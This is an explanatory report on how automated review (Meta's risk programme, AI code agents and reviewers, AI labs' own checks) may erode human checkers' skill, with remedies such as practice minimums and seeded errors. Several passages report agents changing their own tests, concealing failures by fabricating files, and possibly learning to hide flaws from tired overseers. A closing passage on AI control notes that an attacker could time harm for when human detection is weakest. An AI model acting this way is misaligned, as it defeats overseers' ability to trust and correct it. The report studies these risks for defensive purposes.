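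Protti called the results "clear" but gave no error rates, audit findings or comparison with the old process. His only figure for the programme is that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Nagappan reports that RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 software changes, which caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But that comparison makes the system look better than it is, because RADAR selects changes that were already less likely to cause trouble. In a fair test, people and software would review the same products.

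Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou*, summarising the Reuters investigation, reports that technical and security incidents at Meta rose by 40% and the time staff spent resolving them by 70%. These company-wide figures do not show whether risk review got worse, because Meta was also changing much more of its software with AI over the same period, which could explain the increase.

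### The case for automating reviews

Across tens of thousands of reviews a year, human reviewers will treat similar products differently. One reviewer may require a team to delete location data after a day, while a colleague lets another team keep it for a month. Software can apply the same rule to both teams, and it can check a product against hundreds of data protection laws as they change. Protti's strongest argument is that a team can fix a problem easily while it is writing the code, whereas a reviewer who finds it just before launch has to ask for a redesign. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated effort, though she thought people still needed to check them.

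Some of this automation would do little harm to reviewers' skills. Protti says experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Copying a product's details into a form gives little practice in judging whether the product is safe, so reviewers who spend the saved time on difficult cases could become better at their jobs. The main risk to their skills comes from automating the safety judgements themselves.

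Technical controls can also make some checking by people unnecessary. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies privacy controls at the point where Meta's systems access data, so that a requirement still holds as the data moves between systems. Such a control may be more dependable than a reviewer's instruction that an engineer has to remember, but someone still has to decide what the requirement should be.

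### Recognising a novel case

Meta's plan relies on people to review novel cases, but a person or an automated system must first recognise that a case is novel. A product team knows its own feature well but may know little about how similar features have failed. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

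An older failure shows why a questionnaire might miss a novel case even if the team answers honestly. Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, was supposed to limit them to contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC, a coding error in November 2018 let people using the ordinary Messenger app add others to a video call with a child. The safeguards in Messenger Kids did not work with Messenger's feature for adding people to calls. A team working on that feature could have accurately described it as a routine addition to an app for adults, even though the danger came from its connection to Messenger Kids.

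Human reviewers might have missed this too, since the fault was in the code. Software that scans code might have caught it. A questionnaire could also ask whether a feature can reach a child's account, but somebody has to think of that question, most likely a person who remembers this failure or has seen several like it. Sherman's rules also came from decisions people had already made. As reviewers see fewer ordinary proposals, they have less experience to draw on when they write the next set of rules, and they may be slower to notice that an old rule no longer fits.

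### Practice for the reviewers who remain

The job losses are documented, but there are no public measurements of the reviewers' skill from before or after the change, so any loss of skill is undocumented. Whether Meta's reviewers are likely to lose skill depends on how many remain and what they work on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 reviewers handled 30,000 cases a year, or 100 each. Automating 90% of the cases would leave 3,000 for people to review. If all 300 reviewers stayed, each would get ten cases a year and might go out of practice. If Meta kept only 30, each would still get 100, and the cases would be harder than before. Cutting staff could therefore protect the remaining reviewers' skills, but Meta would have only a tenth as many reviewers. If the software then failed or a new law made its rules unusable, 30 people could not take over the 27,000 automated cases, and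 Meta would have to launch fewer products or let some through with little checking.

Novel cases alone may not keep even those 30 competent. Britain's cervical screeners now read fewer slides, but the slides contain more disease, and abnormal cells are similar enough that a screener can learn from each one. Novel products have less in common, so a reviewer who spends a month on smart glasses that record video may learn little that helps with a chatbot for teenagers. Newcomers also risk never-skilling because, like the trainees in the lift office, they would see few ordinary cases to compare with the unusual ones.

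### Auditing the automated decisions

Meta's audits could give reviewers back some of the ordinary cases, if the company samples enough of them and has people judge each one from the beginning. An auditor needs to know only the rules to check that the software applied them to the team's answers. To judge whether the answers were true and the rules suitable, she has to examine the product and imagine how people could misuse it, which takes the same skill as the old reviews.

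If auditors lose that skill, the software will look better than it is. If 1% of the automated decisions are wrong and Meta audits 1,000 at random, about ten of those will be wrong. Auditors who recognise only five will report an error rate of 0.5%, and managers may take that lower figure as a reason to automate more. Meta has not published how many decisions it audits, how it chooses them or what it finds.

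Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before letting the system act on users' posts. Protti describes no such test for risk review. If Meta does run one, it will need skilled reviewers each time it replaces the software, even after the people who learned the work by hand have left.

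### Different treatment in the European Union

Meta told staff in 2025 that decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly than US law does, and Allyn and Bond thought the arrangement might partly shield European users from the changes. But the arrangement only determines which office is in charge, and the Irish office could use the same questionnaire and software.

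If Meta has kept human review, it still has a group of people who practise on ordinary cases. It could also compare their findings on a feature with the instant decision the same feature received elsewhere. This would be a fair test, which its published figures do not provide. Meta has not reported any such comparison, or how many reviewers work in Ireland. The October 2025 reorganisation moved some of the risk department's responsibilities to London, which is outside the EU.

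## Software and AI developers: checking work that AI now writes and reviews

Software companies have long relied on developers to check each other's code. AI agents now write much of that code and other AI systems review some of it, so developers can get less practice at writing and reviewing. Their work is easier to study than Meta's risk reviews because software projects record who reviewed each change, and researchers have tested what developers learn with and without AI.

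### What a code reviewer needs to know

To change a shared program, a developer opens a pull request, which shows the lines she would add or remove. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections if necessary, and approves it. The developer then merges the change into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this review as a way to catch defects and to spread knowledge of the program among its maintainers.

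Suppose the change charges a customer's card and tries again if the payment service does not reply. The code looks sensible and passes a quick test, but if the service took the payment and only the reply was lost, the second attempt would charge the customer twice. A reviewer who once spent a day tracing a double charge will probably ask about this, but one who has never written or repaired such code may not, because no single line is wrong.

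Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, consider debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding especially important for checking AI-written code. A developer with these skills can find an error and work out its cause, understand what the code does before anyone uses it, and judge whether the design is suitable. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. Developers have usually acquired all of these skills by writing code and fixing their own mistakes.

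### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people still acquire these skills when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 professional and freelance programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Both groups could search the web.

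The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz without AI on concepts, debugging and reading code.

According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The gap was largest on debugging. The AI users finished slightly faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

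Participants without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, and those with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and the researchers think resolving them taught participants what the quiz tested. Screen recordings also showed large differences among the AI users.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
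|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

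The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 points higher. This suggests that developers can use AI and still learn. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so telling the others to do the same might not raise their scores as much.

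The experiment measures never-skilling, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. Gan and Gan likewise describe it as evidence about how people form a skill rather than an estimate of long-term decline. The experiment covered only about an hour, and the AI users might have caught up after a few weeks of working with the library. On the other hand, GPT-4o only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which can complete a task with little human involvement.

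Participants without AI scored higher on average than those with it at every level of experience, including among people who had coded for seven years or more. Even a senior engineer has to learn each new tool her company adopts, and she may later have to review code that uses it.

The researchers also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning. The researchers eventually switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. An employer who wanted to test developers' unaided performance would need similar precautions.

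### What developers say about learning

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises research by Balepur and colleagues in which developers using coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less. When they had to extend that work in a second task without an agent, they lost most of their advantage.

Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, though they still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Fewer questions save senior developers time but give them fewer chances to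 notice what a junior has misunderstood.

Other developers say AI has widened their skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what work AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described such work, and some said they had learned new skills from it. Completing unfamiliar work with AI is weaker evidence of learning than completing it alone, since the AI may supply the missing skill every time. These are also self-assessments, like the junior developers' accounts, and Gillen's study of airline pilots showed that people can misjudge their own skills.

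### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The study's main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46, so other changes may account for part of the doubling.

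The company had also grown, so it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the study's percentages to every 1,000 pull requests the company handled before the increase.

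| Human review | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | about 650 |
| A person approved it without comment | 500 | about 1,500 |
| No person reviewed it | 110 | about 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 3,100 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, so reviewers got as much practice at writing comments as before. But these reviews covered a much smaller share of the code, and the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. If reviewers at this company lose skill, the more likely cause is that they now write less code themselves, although the "AI-authored" label does not show how much of each change a person wrote or corrected.

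He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as roughly stable. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate doesn't include faults that nobody has found. The researchers also warn that their measures don't capture incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

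AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so reviewers were not approving AI-written code more readily than other code. Across the company as a whole, however, the amount of code to review grew so much that each portion of it received less human review on average. The company may not be typical, since it encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending.

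Open-source projects, which let outsiders contribute code, often leave even less evidence of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests written by AI agents for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI together had no review or comment from anyone else. These figures probably understate human checking, because some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

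*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people, which the researchers took as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. The comments would be weaker evidence of this if other agents wrote many of them, as they did in the popular projects.

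### Shortcuts developers take when overseeing agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they check agents' work. All the developers used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

Much of their checking happened before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it, and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, partly because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts they took:

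- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The researchers see these as practical ways to cope with more material than anyone can read. For example, tests can catch faults that a tired reader would miss. One developer argued that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for good tests. But a test covers only what its author thought of. In the payment example, a test in which the service always replies would pass. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that coding agents may change their own tests.

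Developers also checked more carefully when the risk was higher. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked.

Few of the difficulties in these interviews are clear examples of deskilling. One developer spent a long time on a tiny change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code and the developer knew it only superficially. That is closer to lost situation awareness. Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This was not deskilling, because they had no earlier knowledge of Go to lose. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of automation bias in such cases.

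The interviews show how some heavy users worked in mid-2025, when they mostly gave agents small tasks. The researchers did not test whether the shortcuts let faults through or whether anyone's skill had changed.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents, and adds that weaker human checking could make the agents worse.

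The argument begins with the amount of material. An agent can produce plans, reasoning, tool-use records and finished work faster than a person can read them. It may also keep asking for permission to continue, and people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. This part of the argument has good support, though it concerns workload and attention rather than lost skill. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled twice as many pull requests mainly by approving more of them without comment.

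The next step in the argument is that people who keep using AI lose the skills they need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on deskilling, reduced critical thinking and reliance on wrong advice, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also draw on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-authored. None of this research directly measures whether experienced developers lose the ability to check code. Shen and Tamkin tested people learning something new. The colonoscopy studies did measure experts before and after they used AI, but their results conflict.

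What the overseer does also matters. A developer who reads each change closely and traces its errors practises some of the skills that checking requires, while one who only approves summaries does not. The claim that overseers lose expertise is therefore more convincing for people who have stopped both doing the work and examining it, and overseeing an agent does not require stopping either.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider what happens to the overseers' decisions. AI companies commonly train language models partly on human feedback, so that answers people rate highly become more likely. Developers also judge agents by measures such as how often users approve of their work. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which ten are flawed. An alert overseer rejects eight of the flawed plans, so two count as successes, while a tired or unskilled overseer rejects only three, so seven do. If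 the company trains the agent on the second overseer's approvals, it rewards more of the flawed plans. It may also reward whatever made them easy to approve, such as a confident summary or the omission of difficult parts, which would make flaws harder for the next overseer to spot.

Unlike a pilot who is out of practice, who does not make the autopilot worse, an overseer whose approvals enter training could make an agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it happening in full. The best evidence is for one part of it, since research they cite found that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. The whole loop would occur only if a company trained on approvals without checking them against a more reliable measure, such as whether the code later failed.

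They also worry that an agent could learn which failures people tend to miss and hide problems where its overseer is unlikely to look. Research they cite has found agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files, but the evidence does not show that agents learn to exploit a particular overseer's weaknesses.

### Objections to the argument

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. They also point to a growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive. Those reports do not show how large the loss is or whether it lasts, and some participants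 in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had already found ways to keep learning while using AI. The objection is therefore plausible for people who have time and a reason to learn, but less convincing for a reviewer whose workload has doubled.

Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving overseers clearer explanations and records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose some tools. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong or can persuade someone to accept a bad decision. They add that no display can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks expertise. They also want organisations to change how people work, including by having them regularly do the task without AI.

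The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences cannot produce them if the people giving those preferences no longer check carefully. Companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would reduce the influence of tired human raters. Mitchell and colleagues think this makes human feedback even less likely to correct a system's mistakes. A company would also need a way to tell when a system was reliable enough to leave alone. If it relied on its staff to judge this, they would still need the skills the company was considering giving up.

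### Entry-level security work

In a penetration test, security testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, usually by hand, to find faults that an attacker could use. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that some experimental agents could match junior penetration testers once they used the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025. One agent's reported success rate was 16 to 25 times higher with newer models. The paper lists the security workforce among the groups these agents affect.

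If companies give agents the tests that juniors used to do, newcomers may lose the work that would have made them senior testers. This would be never-skilling, as with the trainees in the lift office. A senior tester would still have to judge whether an agent's finding was real and whether the agent had stayed within the owner's limits. Happe and colleagues also discuss earlier writing on security education, which concluded that defenders need to learn how to attack. Simulated systems could provide some of that practice without a client.

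There is also a good case for automating these tests. Happe and colleagues describe a field where high barriers to entry and slow manual work lead to sloppy testing and too little security. Many systems that an agent could test might otherwise go untested, and in those cases the agent takes no practice away from junior staff. Evidence that agents can do junior work also doesn't show that companies have hired fewer juniors because of them.

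### AI companies' checks on their own work

Staff at companies that develop AI do their own safety checks: they review code, monitor what agents do, score models in tests, and research how to make models behave as intended. AI can now help with each of these. Dhanorkar and colleagues note a growing use of AI agents as judges and of automated red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). These methods can cover far more cases than people could, but they are limited to the situations and incentives that someone has built into them.

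In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic acknowledged that the 26% is based on ratings made by its own models. Staff could check those ratings by rating a sample of the same projects themselves.

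The figures suggest that Anthropic's staff write much less of the company's code than they used to, and writing code is one of the ways people learn to check it. Neither figure measures how much code staff still check without AI. Engineers could review every line Claude writes, or rely on another model to review most of it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers and the rest larger organisations with notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs that AI had written code. Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines, including on pull requests with no sign of AI. The researchers think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

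AI-written pull requests were typically less likely than other pull requests to get a review from someone besides their author, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted the weight they gave each contributor, which suggests that a minority of very active contributors accounted for much of it. The review rate was lowest for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. It fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, to below 30%. Among projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the larger drop probably came from changes in which projects were in the data.

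These figures cover all kinds of software changes, few of which involve safety reviews. They measure how often people review code and how much they comment, both of which can fall while reviewers' skill stays the same. People who check AI systems for safety may also need to recognise misleading answers or badly designed tests, and the number of comments they leave on code is a poor measure of either ability.

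None of these studies tested AI safety reviewers without AI, either before or after it took over part of their work, so their unaided performance could have declined, stayed the same or improved. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives the most direct reason for concern, because the gap between developers with and without AI was largest on debugging, the skill needed to find errors in an AI system's code.

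## Keeping human checking skill: practice minimums, tests and reserves

If an organisation expects people to take over when an automated check fails, it has to keep them in practice. US rules have required reactor operators and airline pilots to stay in practice for decades. Both have a practice minimum and take regular tests.

### Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

The NRC licenses US reactor operators. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to the federal regulations published in eCFR. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Gan and Gan report that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, and that every operator must pass an operating test each year and practise a set of abnormal events, on a simulator where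 necessary.

The shift requirement keeps operators familiar with the plant, but a quiet shift counts as much as a difficult one. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* defines active work as holding a shift position that requires a licence and carrying out its duties. On a normal day those duties may be mostly monitoring, which Bainbridge thought did little to preserve skill in handling faults. The yearly test and the simulator practice matter because they cover rare events that an operator may never meet on shift.

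eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and allows them to be done in a simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach down to the lowest limit the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls this a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

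The airline rule does not mention the autopilot. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, a rule for charter and commuter flights, is more explicit and requires a captain to have made the landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Airlines also test their pilots in simulators, but the 2016 audit of the FAA found that the agency was not in a good position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

Gan and Gan suggest that any organisation that relies on human checkers could adopt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how much practice people need to detect a stated share of errors. Without that basis, an organisation may lower the minimum when there is too little work to meet it. England has halved the number of slides its cervical screeners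 must read each year.

### Planting known faults

An unaided test needs cases whose right answers the testers already know, and real faults are often too rare to provide enough of them. If one file in 1,000 has a serious fault and an engineer reads 100 files a year, she will see one about every ten years. Her office could seed her files with five errors a year and score how many she catches. This would also give her about fifty times as many faults to find.

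Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work of AI agents and checking whether the overseer catches them. If she misses one, the organisation could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

Airport security has long used threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger on using the results to assess individual screeners, but neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Gan and Gan offer evidence that the inserted pictures also maintain screeners' ability to detect threats. They could plausibly help, because screeners see more threats and can find out at once whether they missed one. But screeners might also learn to recognise the inserted pictures, which would raise their scores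 without making them better at finding real weapons.

Seeded errors measure only how well people find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. The FAA could have planted wrong calculations in Boeing's safety assessments without testing whether its engineers would question an assumption about how fast pilots react. Test cases should also resemble the work people would face in a real failure. If a checking program fails because a new kind of lift comes onto the market, the engineers will have to review unfamiliar designs, and a test on familiar ones will make them look better prepared than they are.

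Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. Staff would then have more reason to watch for planted errors than for real ones.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer who objected to every file would find every planted fault, so a test must also include sound files. The hit rate is the share of faulty files that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound files that she flags. Psychologists combine the two into a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

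d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound files equally often has a d′ of zero, because she cannot tell them apart.

Suppose one engineer flags 50% of faulty files and 5% of sound ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Her colleague flags 79% of faulty files but also 20% of sound ones, so his d′ is almost the same. He finds more faults only because he flags files more readily. If the office compared hit rates alone, it would wrongly conclude that he was more skilled.

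Measuring skill reliably takes many cases. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound files would measure the first engineer's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, her result would be consistent with a true hit rate between about 31% and 69%. A yearly test of this size could reveal a collapse in one person's skill but would miss a gradual decline, unless the office combined results from several people or years.

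### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Gan and Gan used d′ to model how an organisation decides how much human skill to maintain. In their model, people and an automated checker each contribute evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. Human skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and people must work alone when the checker stops working. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including harm from missed errors.

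A better checker lowers the value of human skill while the checker is working, because it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. In the model, training staff to detect half of all errors unaided raises overall detection from about 47% to 72% when the weakest checker is running, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% when the best one is. The training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the best checker buys less of it.

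The skill would still be valuable when the checker failed, but in the model the checker fails on average in only one period out of five, where a period could be a month or a quarter. The table shows what three organisations do after their checkers have worked for a long time without interruption. The organisations differ only in how good their checkers are, and all accept a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
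|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated, using illustrative parameters. The gap closes quickly because each organisation starts rebuilding its skill as soon as the checker fails, and training takes effect after one period. A regulator could not train a new reviewer that fast.

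The organisation with the best checker knows that skill fades and bears the full consequences of every missed error. It accepts missing more errors during failures than the organisation with the weakest checker (41.3% compared with 23.0%) because it misses fewer over the long run (8.8% compared with 15.0%). AccComp's managers, by contrast, did not realise how much skill their accountants had lost. Real organisations may therefore keep even less skill than the model predicts, although professional rules or pride could lead them to keep more.

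The result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. If a tool produces evidence that only an expert can interpret, improving the tool may make expertise more valuable. The result can also reverse when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates only false-alarm rates below about 2.3%.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This supports the idea that people put less effort into a task when their tool is good, but it does not show a lasting loss of skill. Gan and Gan propose a study, not yet run, that would test the model by introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly measuring how well each team detects errors without it.

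### How much skill to hold in reserve

If an organisation plans to retrain its staff only after the automated checker fails, it will have to rely on their existing skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show how to calculate how much skill must be kept in reserve to cover that period.

Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1 to meet the organisation's target, and they keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next. Training that starts when the automated checker fails doesn't help until four periods later, so their existing skill has to last through the period of the failure and the next three.

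| Starting skill | Period of the failure | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Staff who start at exactly the required level fall below it after one period. To stay at the required level of 1 until the training helps, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372. If training took eight periods to help, they would have to start at 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09. Slower training therefore calls for a much larger reserve. At the NRC, hiring and training a new reviewer takes about two years.

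The calculation assumes that nobody is already in training and that checking by hand during the failure does not maintain skill. If trainees who add 0.3 were due to qualify two periods after the failure, a starting level of 1.111 would be enough. Departures would raise the required starting level, since each one lowers the share of skill that survives.

The rate at which people retain their skill is the hardest number to obtain, because an organisation would have to test the same people repeatedly and record how much they practised between tests. The 90% in the example is invented.

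### The cost of a minimum standard

A regulator could require an organisation to detect at least a certain share of errors whenever its checker fails. In the Gan and Gan model, a 50% minimum adds no cost for organisations with the weakest or the intermediate checker, because they already keep enough skill to meet it. For the organisation with the best checker, it raises costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. At least in this simulation, that organisation could pay to keep its people competent and still spend a third less than the 1.203 paid by the organisation with the intermediate checker.

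The case for a legal minimum is stronger when other people bear most of the harm. In the model, an organisation that pays for only 30% of the damage from missed errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that pays for all of it. When the intermediate checker first fails, the organisation that pays for 30% detects 23% of errors, compared with 50% for the one that pays in full. A manufacturer or hospital that does not bear the full cost of an accident has a similar reason to spend too little on practice.

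Organisations can also prepare for a checker's failure in ways that need less human skill:

- **Delay or suspension.** A regulator can postpone approving a lift until the checking program works again, and a company can switch off a service. A pilot in flight has no such option.
- **A second checker.** England's cervical laboratories plan to rely on spare analysers and on other laboratories. This works only if both checkers are unlikely to fail in the same way, for example because they do not share the same faulty reference data.
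- **More false alarms.** If staff in the simulation flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. It must then hold or recheck 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50.

Practice minimums, tests and reserves all depend on someone noticing when the automated checker has failed. The checker can keep producing results after changes in the work have made them unreliable. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring it on new cases with known answers, using the same kind of test that staff take.

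A minimum standard would be especially useful if an attacker could choose when to introduce errors. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards against AI systems that may deliberately do harm, have proposed having people audit a limited number of suspicious outputs. They assume in their analyses that an audit will reveal a successful attack, but that depends on the auditors' skill. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors just after a long run of success ends, and an attacker could wait for that moment. A minimum standard applies at all times, so an attacker could not get below it by waiting. But to meet a strict standard of detecting 99% of errors without the checker, the organisation with the intermediate checker would need 6.3 times as much skill as it keeps.

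### Rotation, friction and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that companies could use to help people oversee AI agents. Some deliberately slow the overseer down so that she thinks before approving. For example, she could record her own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" The agent could also require her to verify certain facts before it takes a consequential step.

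Other measures concern staffing. Overseers would take mandatory breaks and rotate between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. They would also regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep the knowledge they need to judge its output. Managers would drop productivity targets that reward quick approval, and would not assign anyone to approve work they benefit from.

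Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures, and the evidence behind them varies. Friction has some experimental support. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike such systems, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove the friction. These results concern automation bias while people are using the AI, and do not show that friction helps them keep their skills for longer.

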